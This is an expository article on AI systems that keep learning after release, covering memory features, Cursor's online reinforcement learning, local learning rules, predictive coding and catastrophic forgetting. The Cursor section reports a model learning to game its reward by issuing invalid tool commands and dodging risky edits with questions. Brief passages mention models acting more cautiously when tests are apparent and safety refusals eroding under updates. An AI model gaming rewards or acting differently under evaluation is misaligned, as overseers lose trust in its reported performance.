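# Learning After Deployment: Local Plasticity, Representational Drift and the Stability of an AI System's Values

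## Frozen models and systems that keep learning

Continual learning is learning from an ongoing stream of experience. In artificial intelligence, the term now refers mainly to learning that continues after a system's release and has a lasting effect on it. People and animals learn this way all their lives, but most AI models do not. Their developers train them, test them and release them with fixed internal settings, so a model used in June has the same settings as when testers examined it in March. Brains appear to rely on local learning rules, which change each connection between nerve cells using only signals available at that connection, sometimes including one signal broadcast to many connections. An AI system with similar rules could keep changing for as long as people used it. It might lose skills, or come to favour outcomes that its developers had trained it to avoid. This matters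 for safety because developers and governments base much of their confidence in a released model on tests they ran before its release.

### Weights, training and release

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input (such as a question) into an output (the next word of an answer). Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network influences the units after it. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Composer 2.5, a model that writes software, has 1.04 trillion parameters (roughly the same as weights). It uses about 32 billion of them to process each token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

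Training sets the model's weights. The network receives an example, a program measures how far the output is from the one the developers wanted, and an algorithm calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the error. This process repeats over an enormous body of text. In later stages, the developers score whole answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, which is how a model learns to refuse a request for malicious code. The developers don't choose which weights produce that refusal. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, stresses that the results of safety training and ordinary skills are stored in the same weights, and that nothing protects one from changes to the other.

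When an input passes through the network, each unit takes on a value, and the pattern of those values is the network's representation of the input. The network computes a new representation for each input, using weights that persist from one input to the next. If the weights stay fixed, the same input produces essentially the same representation, but changing them can change the representation even when the final answer stays the same.

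A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. Developers can test it, release it, return to it after a mistake, or train it further. Cursor started both its Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 models from the same checkpoint, Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

### Why a test carries over to a frozen model

Oxford AIGI describes the usual life of a model as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After training, the developer fixes the weights. Testers, who may work for the developer or a government institute, examine the model, and the developer then releases those same weights. Conversations with users do not change the released model. User feedback may well go into a later version, but that version gets its own training and tests.

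Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, call the resulting property temporal and user invariance. A given input leads to the same probability distribution over outputs, whoever sends it and whenever they do. (It is a distribution because language models choose their words partly at random.)

Suppose testers draw 1,000 requests at random from those that users send, and a coding assistant writes insecure code in none of them. A standard statistical bound then puts its failure rate on such requests below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the model is frozen, the bound continues to hold as long as users send the same mix of requests. If its weights have changed since the test, the bound still holds for the checkpoint that the testers examined, but it may not hold for the model in use.

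Even for a frozen model, test results can fail to predict behavior after deployment. Users send requests that no tester thought of. A model may behave more cautiously when an input looks like a test. A developer can change the instructions or tools around a model without changing its weights. More and better tests of the same checkpoint can narrow some of these gaps, but if the model keeps learning, further testing of an old checkpoint will not show how later learning changed the model.

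### Four levels, from no learning to learning in the weights

Systems that people describe as "learning from use" differ a lot in what they keep. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort them by where the change happens. Explaining these categories requires two terms. The context window is the text a model processes when it produces an answer, usually including the conversation so far. A session is the set of exchanges that share one context window.

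| Level | What changes during use | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No carry-over between requests |
| In-context learning (CL1) | The content of the context window | Until the session ends |
| Storage-based learning (CL2) | An external store of notes or files | Across sessions, until someone edits or deletes it |
| Parameter-based learning (CL3) | The parameters themselves | Across sessions, until further training or a return to an earlier checkpoint |

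A programmer, for example, asks a coding assistant for a database query. The assistant uses a function that her team abandoned a year ago, and she tells it to use the replacement. At the frozen level, the correction is lost immediately because the model receives her next request without the earlier conversation, and it uses the old function again. With in-context learning, the correction stays in the context window, and the assistant follows it all afternoon. When she opens a new session the next morning, she has to repeat the correction.

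A storage-based assistant saves a user's correction as a note, perhaps one line in a project file, and the software puts that line into the context window whenever she starts work. The correction now lasts for months, but the weights are still exactly those the developer released. If the note is wrong, the user can read and delete it.

At the last level, her correction becomes part of a training update that changes the weights, and no text records it any longer. Oxford AIGI observes that deleting a document is easy, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights. Restoring an old checkpoint would remove the pattern, along with everything useful the model had learned since. The update may also have side effects, because the weights that produce database queries help produce everything else.

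Pacchiardi and colleagues note that both storage and parameters can change separately for each user or centrally for everyone. If the provider maintains one shared model, the habits of the bank's team may show up faintly in suggestions to other customers. Giving each customer a separate copy prevents this, but the copies drift apart and each one needs its own testing.

Let *z*<sub>*s,t*</sub> be the internal state of the system after turn *t* of session *s*, including the conversation, any stored notes and the weights. The four levels differ in which parts of this state can change. Given an input *x*, the system draws its output from the distribution *p*(· | *z*<sub>*s,t*</sub>, *x*). In a frozen system, *z*<sub>*s,t*</sub> = *z*<sub>0,0</sub> for every session and turn, so the output distribution depends only on *x*. If the state can change, a test before release still measures *p*(· | *z*<sub>0,0</sub>,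 *x*), but the programmer at the bank gets outputs from *p*(· | *z*<sub>*s,t*</sub>, *x*).

Pacchiardi and colleagues reserve "frozen" for a whole system that carries nothing forward. The following sections use the more common meaning, in which a frozen model is one whose weights do not change while it is in use. An assistant with a notebook therefore contains a frozen model, although the assistant as a whole adapts. Anyone with the original weights and a copy of the notes can rebuild the programmer's assistant and test it as it now stands, but if the weights had changed, testers would need the new ones.

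Pacchiardi and colleagues also leave out a single round of extra training that a user orders after release, and a new version from the provider. Both change the weights, but each requires a deliberate act, and neither is continuous adaptation to experience.

### What products do in late 2026

Storage-based memory is now common. OpenAI introduced saved memories in ChatGPT in April 2024. At first, these were a list of facts that the system wrote down during a chat, usually at the user's request. A year later, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that draws on past chats to organise memories automatically. A new version began to reach paying users in the United States on 4 June 2026, and Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion* reports that OpenAI later extended it to more countries and plans. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users by the end of September.

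None of this requires changing the weights. Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026) explains that users can inspect and correct what ChatGPT has stored about them, and that a separate setting controls whether OpenAI may use their conversations to improve its models. Users can turn off either memory or the training setting and leave the other on. Deleting information can take more steps than in the example of the single note, because a memory remains after the user deletes the conversation it came from, and the user has to delete both.

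Updates to weights from everyday use are rarer, and the best-documented cases come from Cursor, whose Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they bring a higher reward. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. A model that maximises reward will therefore show a suggestion only when it estimates the chance of acceptance to be above 25%.

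The update's mathematics assumes that the data come from the version of the model Cursor is about to adjust. Once the weights change, the old data no longer meet that assumption, so Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect more. Jain says each round takes one and a half to two hours, with over 400 million requests a day available. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

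In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, which carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that the company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs a set of tests on the new checkpoint and releases it if it passes. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

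The same post reports two unwanted habits. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so these commands brought no penalty, and Composer learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor caught the second habit through monitoring and changed the training to address both. These accounts come from Cursor itself, without outside confirmation, but a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product.

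Cursor's loop is a borderline case of parameter-based learning. Cursor updates the weights from usage at short intervals, but each checkpoint stays fixed while it serves users, and Composer, at least, goes through tests before every replacement. The old four-step sequence still runs, but now several times a day, so an outside evaluator who needs a week to examine a checkpoint may report on a model that Cursor has already replaced thirty times. As of March, Composer was a single shared model, and Cursor was still exploring versions for particular organisations. The start-up Trajectory already sells something similar. According to Inc. Russia, Trajectory's clients connect an open model to their own applications, collect data on how well it works, and have the platform retrain it automatically, while people keep control of the process.

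The law professor Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, and no laboratory appears to have announced one since. Laboratories still release the most capable models as separate versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company had earlier postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria. A company can postpone a model this way only if its release is a distinct event.

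Even so, research is moving towards the last level. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that Google researchers presented on 27 October 2026. During a "wake" phase, a model takes in new information and holds it in short-term components. During a "sleep" phase, it accepts no input, moves that information into newly activated long-term weights, and then trains on examples it has generated. Google's researchers also use the term "dreaming", but their version changes weights, whereas ChatGPT's organises stored memories. In another preprint, from November, a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes that every session began again from the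 original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, and that nobody had yet replicated the result.

Suppose the assistant at the bank did learn from every user by updating its weights. Before release, testers confirmed that it refused to write malware. Some of its users are security specialists who object to refusals for good reasons and are satisfied when the assistant complies. Oxford AIGI describes how updates that reward satisfaction could make the assistant less likely to refuse over thousands of such exchanges, with no attacker involved. The scenario is hypothetical, and the testers in it made no mistake. But if the weights keep changing, it is unclear how far their results still apply.

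## Local learning rules and learning during use

Almost every AI model in use today, including those behind ChatGPT and Composer, learned through backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error in the output. Brains appear to use local rules instead, and they never stop learning. Whether an AI system with local rules would also keep learning depends on what those rules require and what information the system receives while people use it.

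### What backpropagation requires

For example, in a very small network, an input of 1 reaches a middle unit through a weight *w*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5, and the middle unit feeds an output unit through a weight *w*<sub>2</sub> = 2. In the forward pass, each unit's value is what it receives times the weight, so the middle unit takes the value 0.5 and the output is 1. If the correct output is 2, the error is 1.

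In the backward pass, the algorithm calculates how to change each weight to reduce half the squared error. For *w*<sub>2</sub>, it multiplies the error by the middle unit's activity, which gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. For *w*<sub>1</sub>, it must carry the error back through *w*<sub>2</sub>, so it multiplies the error by *w*<sub>2</sub> and then by the input, which gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. It then multiplies each result by a learning rate, which keeps the steps small, and adds it to the weight. With a rate of 0.1, *w*<sub>1</sub> rises to 0.7 and *w*<sub>2</sub> to 2.05, and the output moves from 1 to 1.435.

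The change to *w*<sub>1</sub> depends on an error and a weight from another part of the network. In a deep network, the change to the first layer depends on the weights of every later layer. The computer also has to store the activities from the forward pass because the backward pass uses them. In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the result as update locking, meaning that a layer can neither change its weights nor release its stored activities until the error has come back through all the deeper layers. If developers divide a network into stages on separate processors, each stage must hold the activities for more small batches of data as the number of stages grows.

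### Rules that use only local signals

A local learning rule avoids this dependence. It changes a connection using the activity of the sending unit (presynaptic activity, *x*), the activity of the receiving unit (postsynaptic activity, *y*), the current weight *w*, and sometimes one signal broadcast to many connections.

The oldest example comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the cells on both sides are active together. As a formula, with learning rate *η*:

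Δ*w* = *ηxy*

Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.5, an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. If the receiving unit has no other input, its activity is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the weight increases by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The larger weight produces more activity, so the next increase is larger. Each repetition multiplies the weight by 1.1, so after 50 repetitions it is about 59.

Oja's rule prevents this runaway growth by subtracting a term that depends on the receiving unit's activity and the weight itself:

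Δ*w* = *η*(*xy* − *y*<sup>2</sup>*w*)

With the same numbers, the increase is 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.125) = 0.0375. The weight grows more slowly as it rises and stops growing when it reaches 1. In a unit with many inputs, the rule keeps the square root of the sum of the squared weights close to 1, although no connection has access to the weights of the others.

A three-factor rule adds a broadcast signal *m*, such as a reward:

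Δ*w* = *ηmxy*

The weight in the example rises by 0.05 if *m* is 1 and falls by 0.05 if *m* is −1. If *m* is 0, the weight stays the same however active the two units are. The same pair of activities can therefore strengthen or weaken a connection depending on the broadcast signal, so a system's values may reside in that signal.

Practical systems often combine these ingredients. Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, designed a network in which each of a set of neurons stores a typical example of a category in its incoming weights. Their original algorithm rescaled all of a neuron's weights to a length of 1 after every update, which meant collecting the whole list of weights first. The new rule uses a decay like Oja's instead:

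Δ**w** = *α*(*r***x** − |*r*|*y***w**)

Here **x** and **w** are lists of inputs and weights, *α* is the neuron's own learning rate, and *r* is 1 if the neuron's answer was correct, −1 if it was wrong, and 0 if another neuron won the competition to answer. Suppose the weights are (0.6, 0.8), the input is (0.8, 0.6), *α* is 0.1 and the answer is correct. The neuron's activity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the weights become about (0.622, 0.783). They have moved towards the input, while their length has changed only from 1 to about 1.0004.

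A local rule can also include an error, if the error is available at the receiving unit. *A Backpropagation-Free Feedback-Hebbian Network for Continual Learning Dynamics* (Li and Choa, 2026) adds the term (*t* − *y*)*x* to a Hebbian rule with Oja-style decay, where *t* is the unit's target activity. This works for an output unit, which has a target, but the first layer of the network's forward pathway has none, so it adapts only to the activity it receives. The main difficulty for local learning is giving units in the middle of a network a useful error of their own, and predictive coding is one of the best-developed answers.

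### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of perception, in which each level of the brain's sensory system predicts the activity of another and passes on only what the prediction missed. Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022) explain in *Predictive Coding* that it can also train artificial networks. During training, the network changes its activities before its weights.

For example, in the small network from the backpropagation example, a program holds the input at 1 and the output at its target of 2. The middle unit starts at its forward value of 0.5. Each layer's prediction error is its activity minus the activity that the previous layer predicts. The error is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 at the middle unit and 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 at the output.

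With the weights fixed, the middle unit's activity now changes to reduce the energy, which is half the sum of the squared errors. The output error pushes the activity up in proportion to *w*<sub>2</sub>, while the middle unit's own error pulls it back. If the program changes the activity at each step by a tenth of the size of the energy's slope, the activity goes from 0.5 to 0.7, then to 0.8 and 0.85, and settles at 0.9. The energy falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

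At this point, the errors are 0.4 at the middle unit and 0.2 at the output. Each weight changes by the learning rate times the error at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end. With a learning rate of 0.1, *w*<sub>1</sub> increases by 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.04 to 0.54, and *w*<sub>2</sub> increases by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018 to 2.018. The output error still had to reach the middle unit, but it did so by changing that unit's activity, so the update to *w*<sub>1</sub> used only values from the two ends of that connection.

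Backpropagation changes the two weights in a ratio of 4 to 1, and predictive coding in a ratio of about 2.2 to 1. But Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* that the two methods' error signals converge as the settled activities approach their forward values. They also argue that predictive coding can, in theory, reach the same solutions as backpropagation even when the individual updates differ.

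One part of the procedure is less local than it looks, because the standard equations send the output error back through the same weight that carried activity forward. A physical network with separate return connections would have to keep the forward and return weights matched. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) avoids copying weights by letting the return connections learn their own.

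Two other methods also aim to avoid a separate backward pass. In equilibrium propagation, a network settles once freely and once with its output nudged towards the target, and each connection changes according to the difference between its signals in the two states. The forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, uses real examples and deliberately wrong ones. Each layer adjusts its own weights so that its squared activity is high for the real examples and low for the wrong ones (Chen, 2026, *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*).

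### Does a local rule keep learning during use?

Local rules make learning during use easier because a layer can change before an error has passed back through the rest of the network. This matters most when a system learns from one example at a time, since backpropagation must then run through the whole network for each one. A local rule can restrict its changes to the few connections that were active. Local rules also suit chips that store weights beside the circuits that use them, because the signals needed for an update are already there.

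Even when learning takes fewer resources, developers can still turn it off. Predictive coding networks normally stop learning once training ends. Millidge and colleagues describe a test phase in which the program supplies only the input, the activities settle, and the weights stay fixed.

Even if the weight rule stayed on, this kind of network would have nothing to learn from in that phase. Millidge and colleagues prove that if nothing holds the output at a target, the activities settle at their ordinary forward values. In the small network, the middle unit returns to 0.5 and the output to 1. Both prediction errors are then zero, so neither weight changes. To learn during use, the network would need a target, such as a user's correction. A network that predicted its own next input would get a target each time an input arrived.

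Hebb's rule, by contrast, needs no target, so any input that makes two connected units active together will change the weight between them unless the designer blocks the update. With a three-factor rule, the designer can block updates by setting the broadcast signal to zero. Whether a locally trained system keeps changing during use therefore depends on its learning rule, the signals it receives, and whether its designers leave the rule on.

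Physical devices can also have such a switch. In *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*, Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2025) built a network of resistors that adjust themselves with a rule closely related to equilibrium propagation. Each resistor compares the voltage across it in a free state and in a nudged state. The adjustment is proportional to how long the learning circuit is on, typically 100 microseconds per example in their two-task experiments. If the circuit stays off, the rule makes no adjustment.

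Backpropagation can also run during use. In test-time training, a program rotates each new image and has the network predict the rotation. Because the program chose the rotation, it can compute the error without a human label and backpropagate it to adjust the weights before the network classifies the original image. Some versions restore the old weights after each image, while others keep the changes. Cursor's frequent updates to Composer come close to training during use.

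The same learning schedule can work with both local rules and backpropagation. Zhang and colleagues built a locally trained network that processes a stream of examples while retraining on stored ones through connections that the current input is not using. When it learned handwritten digits two classes at a time, it reached 91.6 per cent accuracy without pausing for offline training. The researchers then gave a backpropagation network a similar schedule. One part of the method, briefly resting units that had just been active, raised that network's accuracy by half a point when it saw each task's data five times and by three points when it saw the stream once. The incoming examples were labelled, however, so the experiment resembles continuous training more than ordinary public use.

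The most extreme frozen model is probably one whose weights are part of a chip. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HC1, a chip on which the start-up Taalas has hard-wired Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. The chip reportedly produces around 10,000 tokens per second for each user, about ten times as many as a graphics processor running the same model. Changing the hard-wired weights would require making a new chip.

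| How the system learned | Weights fixed during use | Weights change during use |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Llama 3.1 8B on the HC1 chip | Test-time training; the backpropagation network of Zhang and colleagues |
| Local rule | Predictive coding networks in their test phase | The local network of Zhang and colleagues; the Loihi 2 network of Hajizada and colleagues |

Locality doesn't determine what happens to earlier learning either. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026) start from a network whose activities settle before its weights change, but they still add a separate signal to protect earlier tasks.

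### Learning on a chip

Loihi 2, a research chip from Intel, can learn locally during use. Its units communicate through brief pulses, or spikes, and circuits on the chip can change connections without sending the weights elsewhere. Hajizada and colleagues used the chip to recognise 40 classes of object in video. If an input doesn't match any stored example closely enough, a novelty detector fires, and an unused neuron copies the input into its weights.

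On the Loihi 2 chip, a prediction and an update together take 0.33 milliseconds and use 0.05 millijoules. A method that retrains on stored examples used 341 times as much energy and took 7.3 times as long on a conventional small computer, the Jetson Orin Nano. After 25 rounds of video, the Loihi 2 network's accuracy was 0.8 percentage points below that of the retraining method. The chip accounts for only part of these savings. When the researchers compared versions of their own algorithm on the two machines, they found that the chip mainly reduced energy use.

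The system on the chip is also simpler than the full learning rule suggests. Each neuron copies an input once and never changes its weights afterwards. If the network makes a mistake, it recruits another neuron. A separate computer compares every answer with the correct label and sends the result back. A fixed, pretrained network turns each video frame into the features that the chip receives. The network on the chip therefore grows during use without changing its older weights, but its answers can still change because a new neuron may win the competition for an input that an older neuron used to recognise.

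### Mortal computation

Any digital computer with the same weights and software can run the same model, so the model survives if one machine breaks. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes Hinton's 2022 description of the knowledge in such a model as "immortal". Hinton contrasted this with mortal computation, in which learning uses the unknown peculiarities of one piece of hardware. The learned settings are useful only on that hardware, so the computation "dies with the hardware".

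The reason to accept this limitation is to save energy. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that hardware can use less energy by letting physical processes perform a calculation directly, instead of simulating it with digital arithmetic. But manufactured components always differ slightly, so a network that learns on one device adapts to that device's components, and the same settings may give different answers on another. Wright and colleagues quote Hinton's argument that a network with a trillion parameters might have to be mortal to run on a few watts.

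The self-adjusting resistors show how such differences arise. Dillavou and colleagues found that the learning circuits added a small unwanted change to every adjustment, mostly because of a tiny voltage error in one kind of component. The direction of this change varied unpredictably from one circuit to the next. As the network approached a solution and the useful signal shrank, the unwanted change came to dominate, and the settings kept changing even after the network had solved the task. Keeping the nudge large and shortening the learning time as the error fell reduced the effect and made learning far more accurate, but the circuits still weren't identical.

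Kleiner points out that Hinton's idea of mortal computation can be read in two ways. On the modest reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation whose details no outside programmer fully knows. On the stronger reading, it goes beyond what a standard digital computation can do. Even the modest reading makes safety testing harder, because if nobody can measure the relevant details of a device, nobody can copy the system exactly for testers to examine or save an exact checkpoint to restore later.

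A mortal system need not learn during use. Wright and colleagues propose devices, such as blocks of specially structured glass, whose physical form would contain the weights of a large model. Manufacturing differences would make each device unique, but most of its weights would stay as manufactured. They suggest that such systems might be easier to regulate, because most learning would happen between generations of hardware, when people could oversee it. They also warn that radiation or repeated temperature changes could damage a device and alter its behaviour. Testers would therefore have to examine individual devices, and re-examine them as they aged, even though no learning had taken place. Loihi 2 can learn during use but is not mortal, because it is a digital chip whose weights could be copied to another chip.

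### How large these systems are in 2026

The largest networks trained with a form of local learning are now language models, but their learning is local only in a weak sense. Yin and colleagues trained models with 340 million, 1.3 billion and 2 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of text. They divided each model's 24 layers into two or four modules and stopped errors from passing between them. Each module learned to predict the next token through its own small additional network, which used a recent copy of the final module's output weights. Ordinary backpropagation still trained the twelve or six layers within each module.

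On a set of standard tests, the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8 per cent with two modules and 45.3 per cent with four, compared with 46.1 per cent for backpropagation. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 21.57 with two modules, 22.21 with four and 20.93 with backpropagation. The gap was smaller for larger models but grew when a model was divided into more modules. The researchers did not try eight modules, because the additional networks would have made training much more expensive. These results therefore provide little evidence about a language model in which every connection learns by itself. The work also aimed to make initial training faster and less demanding of memory, not to let models learn during use. Composer 2.5 is about 500 times as large as the biggest of these models.

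Stricter forms of locality have so far worked at a much smaller scale. Chen developed a forward-forward network for images in which no error passes between the feature-learning layers. It correctly classified 91.8 per cent of images on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images in ten classes. A closely matched backpropagation network beat one version of the method by 2.4 percentage points on that set and by 5.9 points on a similar set with 100 classes. On larger photographs from 100 classes, the forward-forward network classified only 49.4 per cent correctly. A backpropagation network had reached 75.6 per cent, but its design was different, so the two results are not directly comparable. Chen selected the best result on the test images during training, so the absolute scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

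Chen's method did not provide the expected memory savings either. On a graphics processor with 8 gigabytes of memory, it used 7.90 gigabytes and processed 138 images per second, while a memory-saving form of backpropagation used 4.18 gigabytes and processed 157.

Predictive coding has progressed to deeper networks. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a doctoral thesis, reports training networks with more than 100 layers, with competitive results on simple tasks, but says large image collections and language models remain the challenge. For analog hardware, the review *Physical Neural Networks with Self-Learning Capabilities* (2024) finds that some local methods tolerate differences between devices fairly well, while the experimental paper *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) identifies those differences as an obstacle to larger networks.

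The systems that combine local rules with learning during use are smaller still. The main network of Zhang and colleagues has hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, and the one that Li and Choa studied has four sets of 100 learned connections. None of these systems is a general-purpose assistant, and the billion-parameter models of Yin and colleagues had finished learning before testing. A large language model that learns from its users through rules local to each connection is therefore hypothetical as of late 2026. Learning during use through backpropagation is much closer to existing products, and it would also change the weights that testers had examined.

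## Interference and forgetting

Because a network uses the same weights for many inputs, learning one thing can change how it performs at another. This effect is called interference, and it can help or harm. An assistant that learns a new database language might then write better or worse queries in one it already knew. Catastrophic forgetting is severe harmful interference, where new learning destroys most of an earlier skill.

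Backward transfer (BWT) measures interference over a sequence of tasks. Testers record the accuracy on each task just after the network learns it and again at the end of the sequence, and then average the changes. If there are *T* tasks, and *a*<sub>*i,j*</sub> is the accuracy on task *j* after the network has learned task *i*, then:

BWT = (1 / (*T* − 1)) × Σ (*a*<sub>*T,i*</sub> − *a*<sub>*i,i*</sub>), summed from *i* = 1 to *T* − 1

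Suppose a network scores 95 and 90 per cent on its first two tasks just after learning each one, and 75 and 92 per cent on them after learning a third. Its backward transfer, the average change in score on earlier tasks, is (−20 + 2)/2 = −9 points. This average doesn't show that one skill got much worse while the other improved, so anyone who depends on a particular skill has to test it separately.

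Loss of plasticity is a different problem from forgetting, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning new things. Either problem can occur without the other. Testers detect forgetting by retesting the network on old tasks, and loss of plasticity by measuring how well it learns new tasks of the same difficulty or by comparing its learning with that of a newly initialized network.

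### Why new learning overwrites old

A single unit is enough to produce forgetting. The delta rule changes each of the unit's weights in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight carries:

Δ**w** = *η*(*t* − *y*)**x**

Here *t* is the target and *y* is the output, the sum of each input times its weight. Suppose the weights are (0.8, 0.6), and the unit has learned to output 1 for input A = (0.8, 0.6). It now has to learn to output 0 for input B = (1, 0). Its output for B is 0.8, so the error is −0.8. With a learning rate of 1, the weights change by (−0.8, 0) and become (0, 0.6). The output for B is now correct, but the output for A has fallen from 1 to 0.36.

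If the new input is at right angles to A, nothing is lost. Take C = (0.6, −0.8), with a target of 1. The original weights give C an output of 0, so the error is 1 and the weights become (1.4, −0.2). The output for C is now 1, and the output for A is 1.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, as before. In general, training on B changes the output for A by

Δ*y*<sub>A</sub> = *η*(*t*<sub>B</sub> − *y*<sub>B</sub>)(**x**<sub>A</sub> · **x**<sub>B</sub>)

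The last bracket measures the overlap between the two inputs. It is 0.8 for A and B, and zero for A and C.

The delta rule is local because the unit has its own target. It also follows the exact gradient of half the squared error, so backpropagation would make the same changes to this unit. Locality alone therefore does not protect earlier learning. Interference here depends on the overlap between inputs or, in a deeper network, between their representations.

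The unit had enough capacity to learn both A and B, since the weights (0, 1.67) would give the right output for each. But during training on B alone, errors on A had no effect on the weights. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013) describes the extreme case. A system with a convex objective, which has no separate valleys, ends its second task in the same state wherever it started, so it retains nothing from the first task.

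A network's design also affects how much it forgets. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989 by training a network on two groups of addition examples, one after the other. Learning the second group quickly ruined its performance on the first. Ruiz-Garcia (2021), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, used a network whose structure allowed it to learn the procedure for adding binary numbers. This network also learned through backpropagation, but it got better at adding unseen pairs of numbers as training went on.

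### The main remedies and their costs

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), is a form of anchoring. It estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and penalises movement of the important ones. While learning B, the network minimises

½(*t*<sub>B</sub> − *y*<sub>B</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + (*β*/2) Σ *F*<sub>*i*</sub>(*w*<sub>*i*</sub> − *w*<sub>*i*</sub>\*)<sup>2</sup>

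where *w*<sub>*i*</sub>\* is the old value of a weight, *F*<sub>*i*</sub> is its importance and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. For the single unit, the importance of each weight is the square of A's input to it, which gives 0.64 and 0.36. With *β* = 1, the first weight settles at 0.31 instead of 0. The output for A is then 0.61 instead of 0.36, but the output for B is 0.31 instead of the correct 0. A stronger penalty protects A better and leaves B less well learned.

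The second weight stays at 0.6 throughout, although raising it to 1.67 would have solved both tasks. Standard EWC doesn't find this solution because it penalises changes to each weight separately, without accounting for how one weight can compensate for another. Tracking the interaction between every pair of weights would solve the small example, but a modern network has far too many pairs.

EWC has a more serious weakness when old and new categories share one set of outputs. Split-MNIST, a common test, presents handwritten digits two classes at a time. An image of an 8 raises the output for 8 and lowers the outputs for all the other digits, including those from earlier tasks. de Haan and colleagues show that the direction of this interference varies from image to image, while EWC's penalty depends only on the current weights. It can therefore cancel the interference only on average. Their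 results show how much depends on the form of the test:

| Training on Split-MNIST | Accuracy if the test reveals the pair of digits | Accuracy across all ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| One pair after another, no protection | 98.1% | 19.3% |
| EWC | 97.2% | 19.8% |
| Method of de Haan and colleagues | 98.3% | 51.4% |
| Replay with 200 stored images | 98.6% | 71.1% |
| All digits together | 99.7% | 98.2% |

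A network scores about 20 per cent if it recognises only the last two digits it learned and mistakes all the others for them. De Haan and colleagues' method does better because its protective signal changes with each input, but training is much slower because the network must settle through many steps before every update.

Replay mixes old examples into new training. If the single unit keeps alternating between A and B, each round cuts the error for A by 36 per cent. After ten rounds the output for A is above 0.99, even immediately after training on B. Replay requires storing old examples and training on them again. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a backpropagation network with replay reached 68.5 per cent accuracy on Split-MNIST with 200 stored images, 88.8 per cent with 1,000 and 95.2 per cent with 5,000. Their own local network took 8.8 minutes to train when replay accompanied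 every batch of new images, and one minute without replay.

The timing of replay also matters for a system in use. When Zhang and colleagues replayed images only in separate sessions after each pass through the new data, accuracy on earlier digits fell by an average of 38 points after a switch to a new task. When they replayed images during the stream and rested recently active units, it fell by 1.5 points. Testers who examined the network only after its replay sessions would have missed most of the 38-point drop.

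A developer who cannot keep old data can train a second network to generate similar examples. But that generator must also learn from every new task, so it too needs protection against forgetting.

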